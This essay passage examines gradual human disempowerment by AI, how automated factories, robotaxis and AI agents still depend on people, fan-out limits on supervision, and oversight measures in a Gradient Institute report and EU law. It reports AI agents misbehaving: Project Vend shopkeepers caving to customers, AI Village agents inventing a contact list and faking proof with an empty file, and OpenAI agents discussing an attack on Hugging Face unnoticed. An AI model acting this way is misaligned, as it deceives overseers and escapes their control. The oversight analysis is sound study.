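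Jedlička mainly objects that both accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. He thinks people who lose their work and autonomy would organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

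Jedlička also argues that people act on what they believe is coming. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Belief in a prediction can also keep it from coming true, so widespread fear of disempowerment might lead people to prevent it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to an expected breakthrough in AI become strong enough to redirect AI's development. This redirection could happen before the breakthrough or prevent it.

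Jedlička does not expect every country to follow the same path. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of China's economy, and the United States has regulated AI lightly. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent", and for that to happen, all of these very different systems would have to fail. Within a country, some people might grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others might resent machines that limited their choices. Jedlička imagines open conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

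This is a strong objection to the idea that people would lose influence smoothly, but it is less convincing about how the process would end. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also accepts that a government could suppress unrest and become stronger, and that events might match the accounts of gradual loss for a long time before anyone revolted. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a revolt might even be the shock that makes society collapse.

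Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They consider whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, but argue that companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Countries that held back might also fall behind those that did not. They still think intervention is possible, and suggest human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic procedures. But they describe how resistance could fail in much more detail than how it could succeed, so the charge of one-sidedness is largely fair.

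Jedlička's own example of the screenwriters also gives Kulveit and colleagues some support, because a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. If people's power to resist falls as machines replace them, they have to act early. But Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before it is complete. While wages are rising, people may see little reason to act, even though that is when they have the most power to change course.

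Another commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* thought that economic incentives act too slowly to be the main danger. If people lose control to anything other than misaligned AI, the commenter thought, it will more likely be through a coup, propaganda or lobbying that AI makes easier. Its authors replied that coups and lobbying become much easier once people have no economic role. If so, a slow loss of economic importance could still matter a great deal, even if people then lost control suddenly.

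### What would count as evidence

Estimates of how likely this is are not yet reliable. Critch put the chance of gradual extinction at at least 10% in 2021 and, according to Kulveit and colleagues, the chance of a similar outcome at about 50% in 2024.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws have become. These figures would measure how far AI had replaced people, but a society might replace nearly all its workers and still look after them. A direct test would measure whether institutions serve people worse as they depend less on people's work.

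The argument would gain support if governments that collected more revenue from AI companies and less from wages cut schools and health care even though they could afford more. The evidence would be stronger if the cuts fell mainly on people with no property and little political influence. The argument would also gain support if people repeatedly voted to restrict an automated system and the votes didn't change how it ran, or if police forces and armies no longer needed any person's consent to act against a crowd.

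It would count against the argument if a government kept supporting people who would never work, through several elections and at substantial expense. Norway already provides some evidence of this. The evidence would be stronger if people whose work nobody needed could still force a company or a ministry to make an expensive change. A cheap concession would prove little, because people could receive many of those while losing relative influence. It would also count against the argument if countries that limited AI stayed prosperous and secure, since Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to harm them.

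Nobody can yet fully test whether institutions would keep serving people whose work they no longer needed, because even highly automated companies and governments still need many people. Rising wages would not be evidence either way, because Kulveit and colleagues' model also predicts them at first. Job losses alone would be weak evidence, since people can lose their work and keep their votes and income.

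## How far do automated systems still depend on people?

Even a highly automated plant needs some people, and automation tends to leave them the hardest part of the job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about process industries, where an operator sits in a control room and takes over when something goes wrong.

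A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates everything he knows how to automate and leaves her the rest. Suppose she used to make 100 adjustments in a shift, 99 of them easy. Once a computer makes the easy ones, she makes only the difficult one, without the practice that used to prepare her for it.

An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, in a few steps. An operator who has spent years watching a screen may overshoot, correct and overshoot again, and she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her last correction. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over after an alarm doesn't have that long.

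Bainbridge cites studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to watch for them, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can write numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. She also reports a concern that automated plants relied on skills that operators had gained by running them by hand, and that the next generation would not have. A plant can therefore employ fewer people every year while depending more on those who remain, so staff numbers are a poor guide to what would happen without them.

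### Factories with the lights off

A few factories run unsupervised for long stretches. The best known belongs to Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots. Null and Caulfield (2003) reported in *Fade to Black*, an article for the magazine *Business 2.0*, that robots there built about 50 other robots every 24 hours and could work unsupervised for up to 30 days. They stopped when the building had no room left for finished robots, which trucks then took away.

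The robots that built other robots did not form a closed production loop, though they may sound like what Butler feared. Someone still had to supply the parts, and a month is short compared with a factory's lifetime.

Other highly automated factories keep a small staff. In the New York Times article *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*, Markoff (2012) described a Philips plant in the Netherlands where 128 robot arms made electric shavers in three shifts a day. The plant had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a Philips plant in China that relied on manual work.

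Repairs alone can keep many people busy. Toyota has estimated that factory automation could require 400,000 robots, according to Automation World's *Robots Need The Bigger Picture* (2026). If each robot ran for 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, between breakdowns, eight would break down every hour, or 192 a day. If each repair took ten hours of work, 240 people would have to work an eight-hour shift every day to keep up. That is only one repairer for about 1,700 robots, but the factories would gradually stop without them.

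Coordination can increase this dependence on people. Automation World points out that one robot's malfunction can affect another that is working perfectly. If 100 robots work in a line and each runs 99.9% of the time, all 100 run at once only about 90% of the time, because 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. If the line has no spare stock between stations, one broken robot stops the other 99 until somebody fixes it, whereas a broken robot that works separately can wait for a repair.

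An unstaffed factory buys from companies that have staff. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, counts the labour at every stage of a supply chain, not just the last. By this measure, about half of the value of computers and electronic products made in the United States still goes to labour, and the share has been very stable. He thinks nothing has yet been completely automated in this sense, though he expects some goods will be.

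### Who answers when a taxi asks for help?

When a driverless taxi meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request for advice to a remote helper in an operations centre. The helper looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether to follow the suggestion.

In February 2026, Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per helper. Its Chinese competitor WeRide (2026) says it has gone from 10 vehicles per helper in 2024 to 40. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports 20 vehicles per helper for Pony AI, another Chinese company, and only 3 for WeRide in Saudi Arabia. It also cautions that the companies drive in different places and their services differ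 in many details.

Cars per helper is a crude measure because the fleet may include parked cars and the ratio doesn't show how busy the helpers are. A better measure is helper time per ride, which can be estimated from Waymo's other figures. With 70 helpers on duty at all times, they work a total of 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took an average of about 106 seconds of helper time, including time spent waiting for requests. A taxi driver spends more than eleven times as long on a 20-minute ride.

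The helpers therefore do a small fraction of what a driver would do. The website Human Progress concludes from the same staffing figures that Waymo's system handles the vast majority of driving situations without requesting human input. That may be true, but the figures don't show it, because a car can send a request and then solve the problem before anyone answers. To settle the question, Waymo and its competitors would have to publish how often their cars request help and how often the answer changes what the car does.

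In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how often their remote helpers intervene. All seven refused to disclose this, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In its published reply, Waymo added only that its cars resolve most of their requests for help before a helper answers.

Several companies say their vehicles stay safe even if no helper answers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that one of Aurora's driverless trucks would then carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Bainbridge recommended much the same for any process that is simple and cheap to shut down. But stopping causes little disruption only when few vehicles do it at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo explained afterwards that a spike in its cars' requests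 for confirmation had delayed answers and added to congestion. An average of 43 cars per helper therefore doesn't show that there are enough helpers when many cars need help at once.

Remote helpers can also make things worse. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a helper and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Waymo's software can reject bad advice, but it did not in this case.

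Remote work solves part of Bainbridge's problem, since a helper who serves dozens of cars may get enough requests to stay in practice. But this works only for common requests. Tesla lets its helpers drive a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour, but only as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained helper move a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, and the company told Markey in a letter that nobody had used it outside training. The first person to use it on a real road will have only that training to rely on and will probably be dealing with an emergency.

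The helpers are also a small part of the staff. Waymo's letter lists mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, service specialists who prepare the cars for passengers, security staff, and professional drivers who test the technology. These people could all be absent for an hour without a passenger noticing, but the service could not run for long without them.

People can also return to work that a machine had taken over. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week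 on other streets. Waymo says they have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A car can be safer than people on average and still handle one kind of situation badly enough to need a person for it.

### The people outside the frame

Robotaxi companies acknowledge their remote helpers, but the audience at a robotics demonstration may never learn that anyone helped. *Behind the Curtain*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech programme, draws on a year of research inside a robotics laboratory. At one demonstration, a humanoid robot hugged a speaker when he asked it to, while a person just out of view, wearing a virtual-reality headset, controlled its every movement.

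At a robot race, four engineers accompanied one team's humanoid around the course. Two supported a frame that would hold the robot if it fell, and two steered it by keyboard and remote control. The camera operator stayed close to them but filmed only the robot. In the laboratory, repairs routinely took at least ten hours of continuous work, and some took several people up to two weeks. When a four-legged robot lost its connection, an engineer laughed and said there were thirty possible causes.

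Just Tech argues that machine autonomy is a performance and that the important question is whose work sustains it. This is true of the hug and of the Moltbook posts that people prompted. But the argument groups together the work of training a robot and the work of operating one. The engineers who spent months teaching a robot to open a bottle may never have to teach it again, whereas the operator in the headset has to be there for every hug. Only the operator's work shows that the finished machine still depends on people from one minute to the next.

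The essay is stronger on responsibility. If a company presents a machine as acting alone, an injured person may not know that somebody advised it, or whom to ask about the advice. (It gives the impression that Waymo's remote helpers are all in the Philippines. According to Waymo, about half are, and the rest are in the United States.)

We can't tell from one laboratory how much help commercial robots need. Because people are still changing research robots, they break down more often than commercial ones. Even so, anyone watching a short video of a robot at work should ask how many people were in the room and what they were doing.

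### Agents that run a shop

AI agents don't need mechanical maintenance, so they depend on people mostly for judgment. Anthropic tested this by letting a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and described the results in *Project Vend* (2025). The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

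The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent didn't take the offer. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Customers talked it into discounts, and it offered a special discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up nearly all of its customers.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and added another agent as chief executive. The shop began to make money, though Anthropic thought this might have been despite the chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Procedures such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price seem to have helped more.

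A likely explanation is that both agents were too eager to please. One agent can take over supervising another only if it catches the other's mistakes. In one case, both agents were ready to buy onions at a fixed price for delivery months later, until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

Anthropic both ran and reported this experiment. The customers were also unusually keen to trick the agents, so an ordinary shop might need people to step in less often. Its customers might not know about the onion law, though.

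### Agents that do research

AI companies now use agents to help build their next models, and two published figures on this in September 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range.

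Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The two figures cannot be compared directly because one is a share of a company's research and the other is a share of completed tasks.

OpenAI's figure covers only successful tasks, so agents completed a smaller share of all attempted tasks alone than it may suggest. For example, if agents attempted 100 such tasks, 60 succeeded, and more than 30 of those needed a person, the agents completed fewer than 30 of the 100 alone. The figure also doesn't measure how much help they got. A researcher who types one sentence and a researcher who rewrites half the code both count as having intervened.

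Even so, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, and it makes Bainbridge's argument more relevant. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, applies her paper to offices where agents do the work and a person watches in case something goes wrong. A researcher who no longer writes experiments may gradually lose the ability to spot their flaws. The people who supervise these agents now learned their trade by doing the work, which their successors may not have done.

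### Which reasons would survive better machines?

A repairer works in an automated factory because no machine can do her job. A self-driving bus in China carries a safety officer because official guidelines require one, and a café may employ a barista because customers like being served by a person. Better machines would affect these three jobs differently.

The repairer's position is the weakest in the long run, but it may last longer than an engineer would expect, because a robot that could do every repair might still cost more than she does. Bainbridge noted that the value of the product may not justify automating some parts of a process. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, gives the example of telephone operators. Machines replaced them gradually between 1920 and 1940, even though the technology already existed. Many of the operators then found other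 work at lower pay.

Whether a legal requirement survives depends on its purpose. Better cars would end California's freeway ban, which will remain until Waymo shows that its vehicles can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow fully autonomous taxis to operate with nobody on board, but call for at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Human Progress attributes this ratio partly to concern about the jobs of millions of taxi drivers, and says that China has since loosened it. WeRide's 40 vehicles per helper would be consistent with a looser rule, but neither source establishes the current one.

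A rule meant to protect jobs, or to keep a person accountable for decisions, would still have a purpose if machines never made mistakes, but it would become more expensive to keep. A fleet of 3,000 taxis needs 1,000 officers on duty at once if the rule requires one for every three taxis, and 75 if it requires one for every 40. By getting the rule changed, the company would save the wages of 925 people on every shift, and it would have a good safety record to show the regulator.

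Customers who want a person might still want one however good machines become, since no improvement can make a machine human. Imas calls the part of the economy that depends on this preference the relational sector. It could include far more than performers. A machine might do all of a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, but patients might still pay more to hear the result from a person who can comfort them.

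In one of Imas's experiments, people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued it much more highly if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, while the price of the AI print did not change. This suggests that people were paying for a connection with the artist, and that mass production weakens it. But an art print is an easy case. Imas says economists don't have the data to tell which jobs customers would pay extra to have a person do, or how much extra they would pay.

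People might also want human services but spend little on them. Trammell imagines a Mongolian in the distant past predicting what would stay scarce once machines could make things. The Mongolian might have expected people to tire of yogurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found thousands of new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects something similar with AI but thinks it could go either way. If people quickly had enough of everything machines make, they would spend more of their money on human services.

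Driverless taxis show how easily people can give up this preference. Passengers take half a million Waymo rides a week without a driver, though they might have insisted on one for safety or company. Some may even prefer not to have a driver.

Only the repairer's job exists because the machines need repair. The safety officer and the barista have jobs because other people want them there, and these jobs depend on those people having the power to enforce a rule or the money to buy a coffee.

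## What keeps people in control of machines that coordinate?

China's 2023 guidelines require one safety officer for every three taxis, and a rule like that depends on a judgment about how many machines one person can look after. A person who has lost track of her machines can't control them, even if she has a stop button for each one. Researchers who study teams of people and robots use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can supervise, and they have a simple formula for it.

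### How many robots can one person supervise?

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it. The formula is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can supervise at most 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 robots. The added 1 is the robot she is attending to while the other nine work. She spends a minute on each in turn, and as she finishes with the tenth, the first needs attention again. It would be sensible to give her fewer than ten, because this schedule leaves her no free time.

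Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes raises the fan-out to 19, and so does halving the interaction time to 30 seconds. But a supervisor who hasn't looked at a robot for 18 minutes may need longer to work out what it has been doing. If each interaction then takes 3 minutes, the fan-out is 18 ÷ 3 + 1 = 7, below the original 10, so robots that are better at working alone can reduce the number one person can supervise. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) therefore treats a supervisor's free time for other robots as depending on both the interface design and the robot's autonomy.

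The number of robots per operator in experiments is modest. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots in that study levelled off at about eight, and also reports tasks where it did not level off. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier findings of eight to twelve robots per operator. It adds that one command can go to many robots at once, so sending twenty drones to search a street may take an operator little more time than sending one.

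*FleetScape* (2026) used a version of the formula to choose fleet sizes for a study of drone pilots. In trial runs, each drone needed a person about once every 263 seconds. Roughly half of these interactions were take-offs after charging, which needed about 5 seconds of attention. In the rest, the person either set a new route, which took about 51 seconds, or controlled the drone manually, which took about 38. The average interaction therefore took between 22 and 28 seconds, which gives a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12.

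### When one fault stops many

The formula assumes that robots need help one at a time and that a robot waiting for help delays only itself. Both assumptions often fail when robots coordinate.

Even unrelated robots rarely call for help exactly in turn. In the example with ten robots, each works 90% of the time if they do. If the calls come at random and vary in length, with the same averages, queues form and each robot works only about 75% of the time.

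Now suppose that the ten robots share one narrow aisle, so that a fault in any of them stops them all. With ten robots that can each fail, the group runs for an average of only 0.9 minutes before it needs a minute of attention. All ten robots then work 0.9 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 47% of the time, although the robots are no less reliable and the supervisor is no slower than before. (Dependence can also save work, since clearing a single fallen box may restart the whole group.)

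An average workload can hide this problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help one robot needed while it practised four tasks, then calculated the load that ten robots would put on one person. In the most demanding task, which involved a test tube, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds, so ten robots would occupy a person about 31% of the time. If the robots' calls were unrelated, two or more would need help at once only about 4% of the time. But nobody ran ten robots together, and the paper notes that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot might wait. A power cut in San Francisco set off a surge of requests from Waymo's cars. If a power cut stopped all ten robots, the last would have to wait while the person dealt with the other nine.

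Programs that share a flaw cause a different problem, because they may not ask for help at all. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes how AI agents built on similar models can all make the same mistake with high confidence. A supervisor who relies on several agents to check one another sees them agree and takes this as a sign that the answer is right. The explainer cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Such agents would look easy to supervise under the fan-out formula, because they rarely ask for help.

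Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, propose a model that they say is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time. Better models should help companies set safer limits on the number of machines per person. Such limits protect people's ability to control the machines and, as a side effect, keep a few more people employed, but they don't ensure that the machines work for anyone's benefit.

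### What makes control meaningful?

A supervisor can keep up with her robots and still have little control over them. Suppose ten robots each send her a route to approve every 30 seconds. She reviews every route, but she has only three seconds for each and may not notice that one crosses the aisle where a colleague is kneeling.

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from debates about autonomous weapons, in which many people wanted more than a soldier who presses a button without knowing what will follow. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

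Tracking means the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The engineer asleep at home doesn't want the robots to hit anybody. If they slow down whenever a person steps into the aisle, they respond to her reason without anyone waking her. They fail this condition if they keep going because no one programmed them to account for people when planning routes, even if she is awake and approving those routes.

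Tracing means that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands both what the system can do and that others can rightly hold her responsible for it. A company can't meet this condition just by putting a name on a form. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system she had little control over, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

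This is a better standard than counting how often a person clicks "approve", because it correctly identifies the sleeping engineer as in control and the busy supervisor as not. It can also be tested in practice. A warehouse manager could announce that a school group will visit on Tuesday, then see whether anyone knows how to make the robots keep clear of the children and how long the change takes.

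Coordination makes both conditions harder to apply. When the two shops' pricing programs respond to each other, tracing can work for each program but fail for the prices they produce together.

Tracking also depends on whose reasons count as relevant. When two petrol stations' programs keep prices high, they respond very well to the owners' desire for profit and not at all to drivers' reasons. So meaningful human control mainly protects people as controllers, and protects them as beneficiaries only if somebody has decided that their reasons count too.

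### Do people mind when robots exchange messages silently?

People can't object to what machines are doing unless they know about it, and machines usually exchange information in ways that people nearby can't follow. Williams, Briggs and Scheutz, in *Covert Robot-Robot Communication* (2015), tested how people react when robots do this.

The researchers told each participant that a room full of boxes was a power plant after a nuclear disaster. Two robots would search it, one for survivors and one for radiation. The participant had to decide which robot did which job and in what order each would visit the four quarters of the room. But only one robot turned up. It said the other robot was still charging and offered to pass on that robot's instructions.

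For half of the participants, the robot drove up to its partner and repeated the instructions aloud, and the partner answered "Okay". The other participants heard no such exchange, and when they entered the room, the partner was already carrying out the instructions. People in a nearby room were actually steering both robots. Afterwards, each participant filled in a 64-item survey.

The first experiment, with 28 people, found no clear difference between spoken and silent messages. The two robots looked very different, one upright and sleek and the other squat, so the researchers swapped the robots' roles and repeated the experiment with 28 new people. Across both experiments, the 56 participants rated silent robots as creepier (3.29 against 2.12 on a scale from 1 to 9), but not as less trustworthy, less cooperative or more efficient.

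The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. Both averages are near the "not creepy" end of the scale. Only one of the study's four predictions held up, the one about creepiness (p = .02). If none of the four effects were real, four independent tests would still have about an 8% chance of producing at least one result that strong. Nearly all participants were students meeting these robots for the first time, and people might well get used to silent robots after working with them for a week.

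Williams and colleagues suggest that robots could send data silently and also say it aloud for the people present. This might make people more comfortable, but it might not give them more control. A participant who heard the first robot relay the wrong instruction would at least know that something was wrong, though she had no chance to correct it in the experiment. The spoken version might also leave out some of the data sent silently, and people in a warehouse with hundreds of robots would soon stop listening.

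People can usually read the messages that AI agents send one another, because most agents write in ordinary language. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which reading the messages was not enough to keep people in control. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. One invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another to look it up. The second created an empty file with a suitable name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list existed. People could read everything and repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but the four kept looking for four days, until somebody stepped in and ended the search.

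In July 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote mostly readable messages about attacking Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI noticed for days. Readable messages help people stay in control only if somebody has the time to read them and the power to act. They are still worth having, because an investigator can't reconstruct what went wrong from messages nobody understands.

### What the Australian report suggests

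The AI Village case comes from a report that Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources and published on 10 August 2026. Reid and colleagues list options for organisations that use AI agents based on language models, and say who could carry out each one. They say they make no policy recommendations and prescribe no particular measures. They don't cover physical robots, though much of their advice on supervision would suit people operating robots from a control room.

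Reid and colleagues start from the premise that agents can act faster than people can review them. An overloaded reviewer begins to trust the output and approve requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skill to judge them. This can go on for a long time before a serious mistake gets through. They suggest that an organisation set a maximum number of reviews that one person can sustain, and slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers when requests exceed it.

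Suppose ten agents each send 12 requests an hour and a careful review takes two minutes. One person can review 30 of the 120 requests. The organisation can hire three more reviewers, cut the number of requests, or let an automatic rule handle the 90 that are low-risk and easy to reverse. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping human review for actions that are unusual, irreversible or likely to have serious effects.

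They also propose that an organisation test its reviewers by slipping known errors into the stream of requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 18 of 20 with plenty of time but only 11 of 20 on a normal working day, overload accounts for the 7 additional misses. This seems to me one of the most useful ideas in the report, because it replaces the claim that "a human reviews every decision" with a measurement that can show when review is failing. It would work equally well for people who supervise robots.

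Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, cut off its tools or undo what it has done, because approval alone doesn't let them intervene. An agent can start others and leave them running, so a shutdown should stop those too.

Reid and colleagues suggest designing the messages between agents so that people can follow them. In one of their examples, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had been required to fill in a form, the empty boxes for the airport and class of travel would have made the booking agent ask before booking. A form also gives a reviewer something short to read. But Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's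 explanation of its actions may not match its actual reasoning.

Agents from different organisations are harder to control, because no single organisation can stop the whole system. In another of the report's examples, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A cooling-off period would give the buyer time to cancel. Delays between a decision and the transaction, and pauses like those in share trading, could also slow a chain reaction among many agents.

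Nearly all of these measures keep people as controllers. The suggestion that organisations reserve a share of decisions for people also protects them as workers, and is meant to preserve the skills that Bainbridge feared operators would lose. All the measures take time or money, though, so a company whose rivals skip them may decide that it can't afford them, and the report can't compel anyone to adopt them.

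### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely with a button or something similar. The article specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

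The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and assigning tasks to workers according to their behaviour or personal traits. A program that only sends robots to shelves is not on the list, so the Act may cover the software that directs a warehouse's staff but not the software that directs the robots beside them.

Companies don't have to comply yet, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 14 doesn't specify how many systems one person may oversee, and courts and regulators will have little occasion before those dates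 to decide whether one person can "effectively" oversee forty.

The article also deals with each system separately. Two companies could each have a trained overseer, a clear display and a working stop button, yet their systems could together produce a result that neither overseer understood or could prevent.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, addresses coordination more directly. If a manufacturer designs machines to work together, their stop controls must also be able to halt any connected equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. For example, a worker who stops a robot arm because it has caught a colleague's sleeve should not have to find a separate button to stop the conveyor.

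The regulation also has rules for mobile machines that work without an operator. Where relevant, such a machine must have a function that lets a supervisor receive information remotely and stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not run when that function is off. An inspector can check that the function works more easily than that the supervisor is paying attention. Some machines that learn and act with varying autonomy must also communicate to their operators, in terms the operators can understand, what they are about to do and why. Williams and colleagues proposed something similar for robots that communicate with one another, but the regulation concerns what a machine communicates to people.

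These rules protect people's control over machines and the physical safety of anyone who works near one. They don't protect jobs, so a factory could replace fifty workers with one supervisor and still comply.

### Control on whose behalf?

Most of these measures give power to whoever runs the system. This helps other people when their interests match the operator's, as they usually do when a robot is about to hit somebody, but much less when the operator gains from the harm.

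Sellers usually gain when their pricing agents collude, so Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace's operator watch for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved. This is one of the few measures in their report that protects people mainly as beneficiaries, and it depends on the operator valuing low prices more than pleasing its sellers.

The AI Act offers some protection to people affected by AI systems. Human oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. A woman denied benefits partly because of a program's output could use the explanation to challenge the decision. But protecting people from harm is a lower standard than benefiting them, and a system can meet it while doing very little for most people.

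These measures also do not prevent the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which Reid and colleagues place outside the scope of their report. A risk manager who checks one system at a time could approve every step of that loss.

Even if the junction for driverless cars had a trained supervisor with plenty of time, a clear account of every booking and a working stop button, the woman at the kerb would still wait as long as before.
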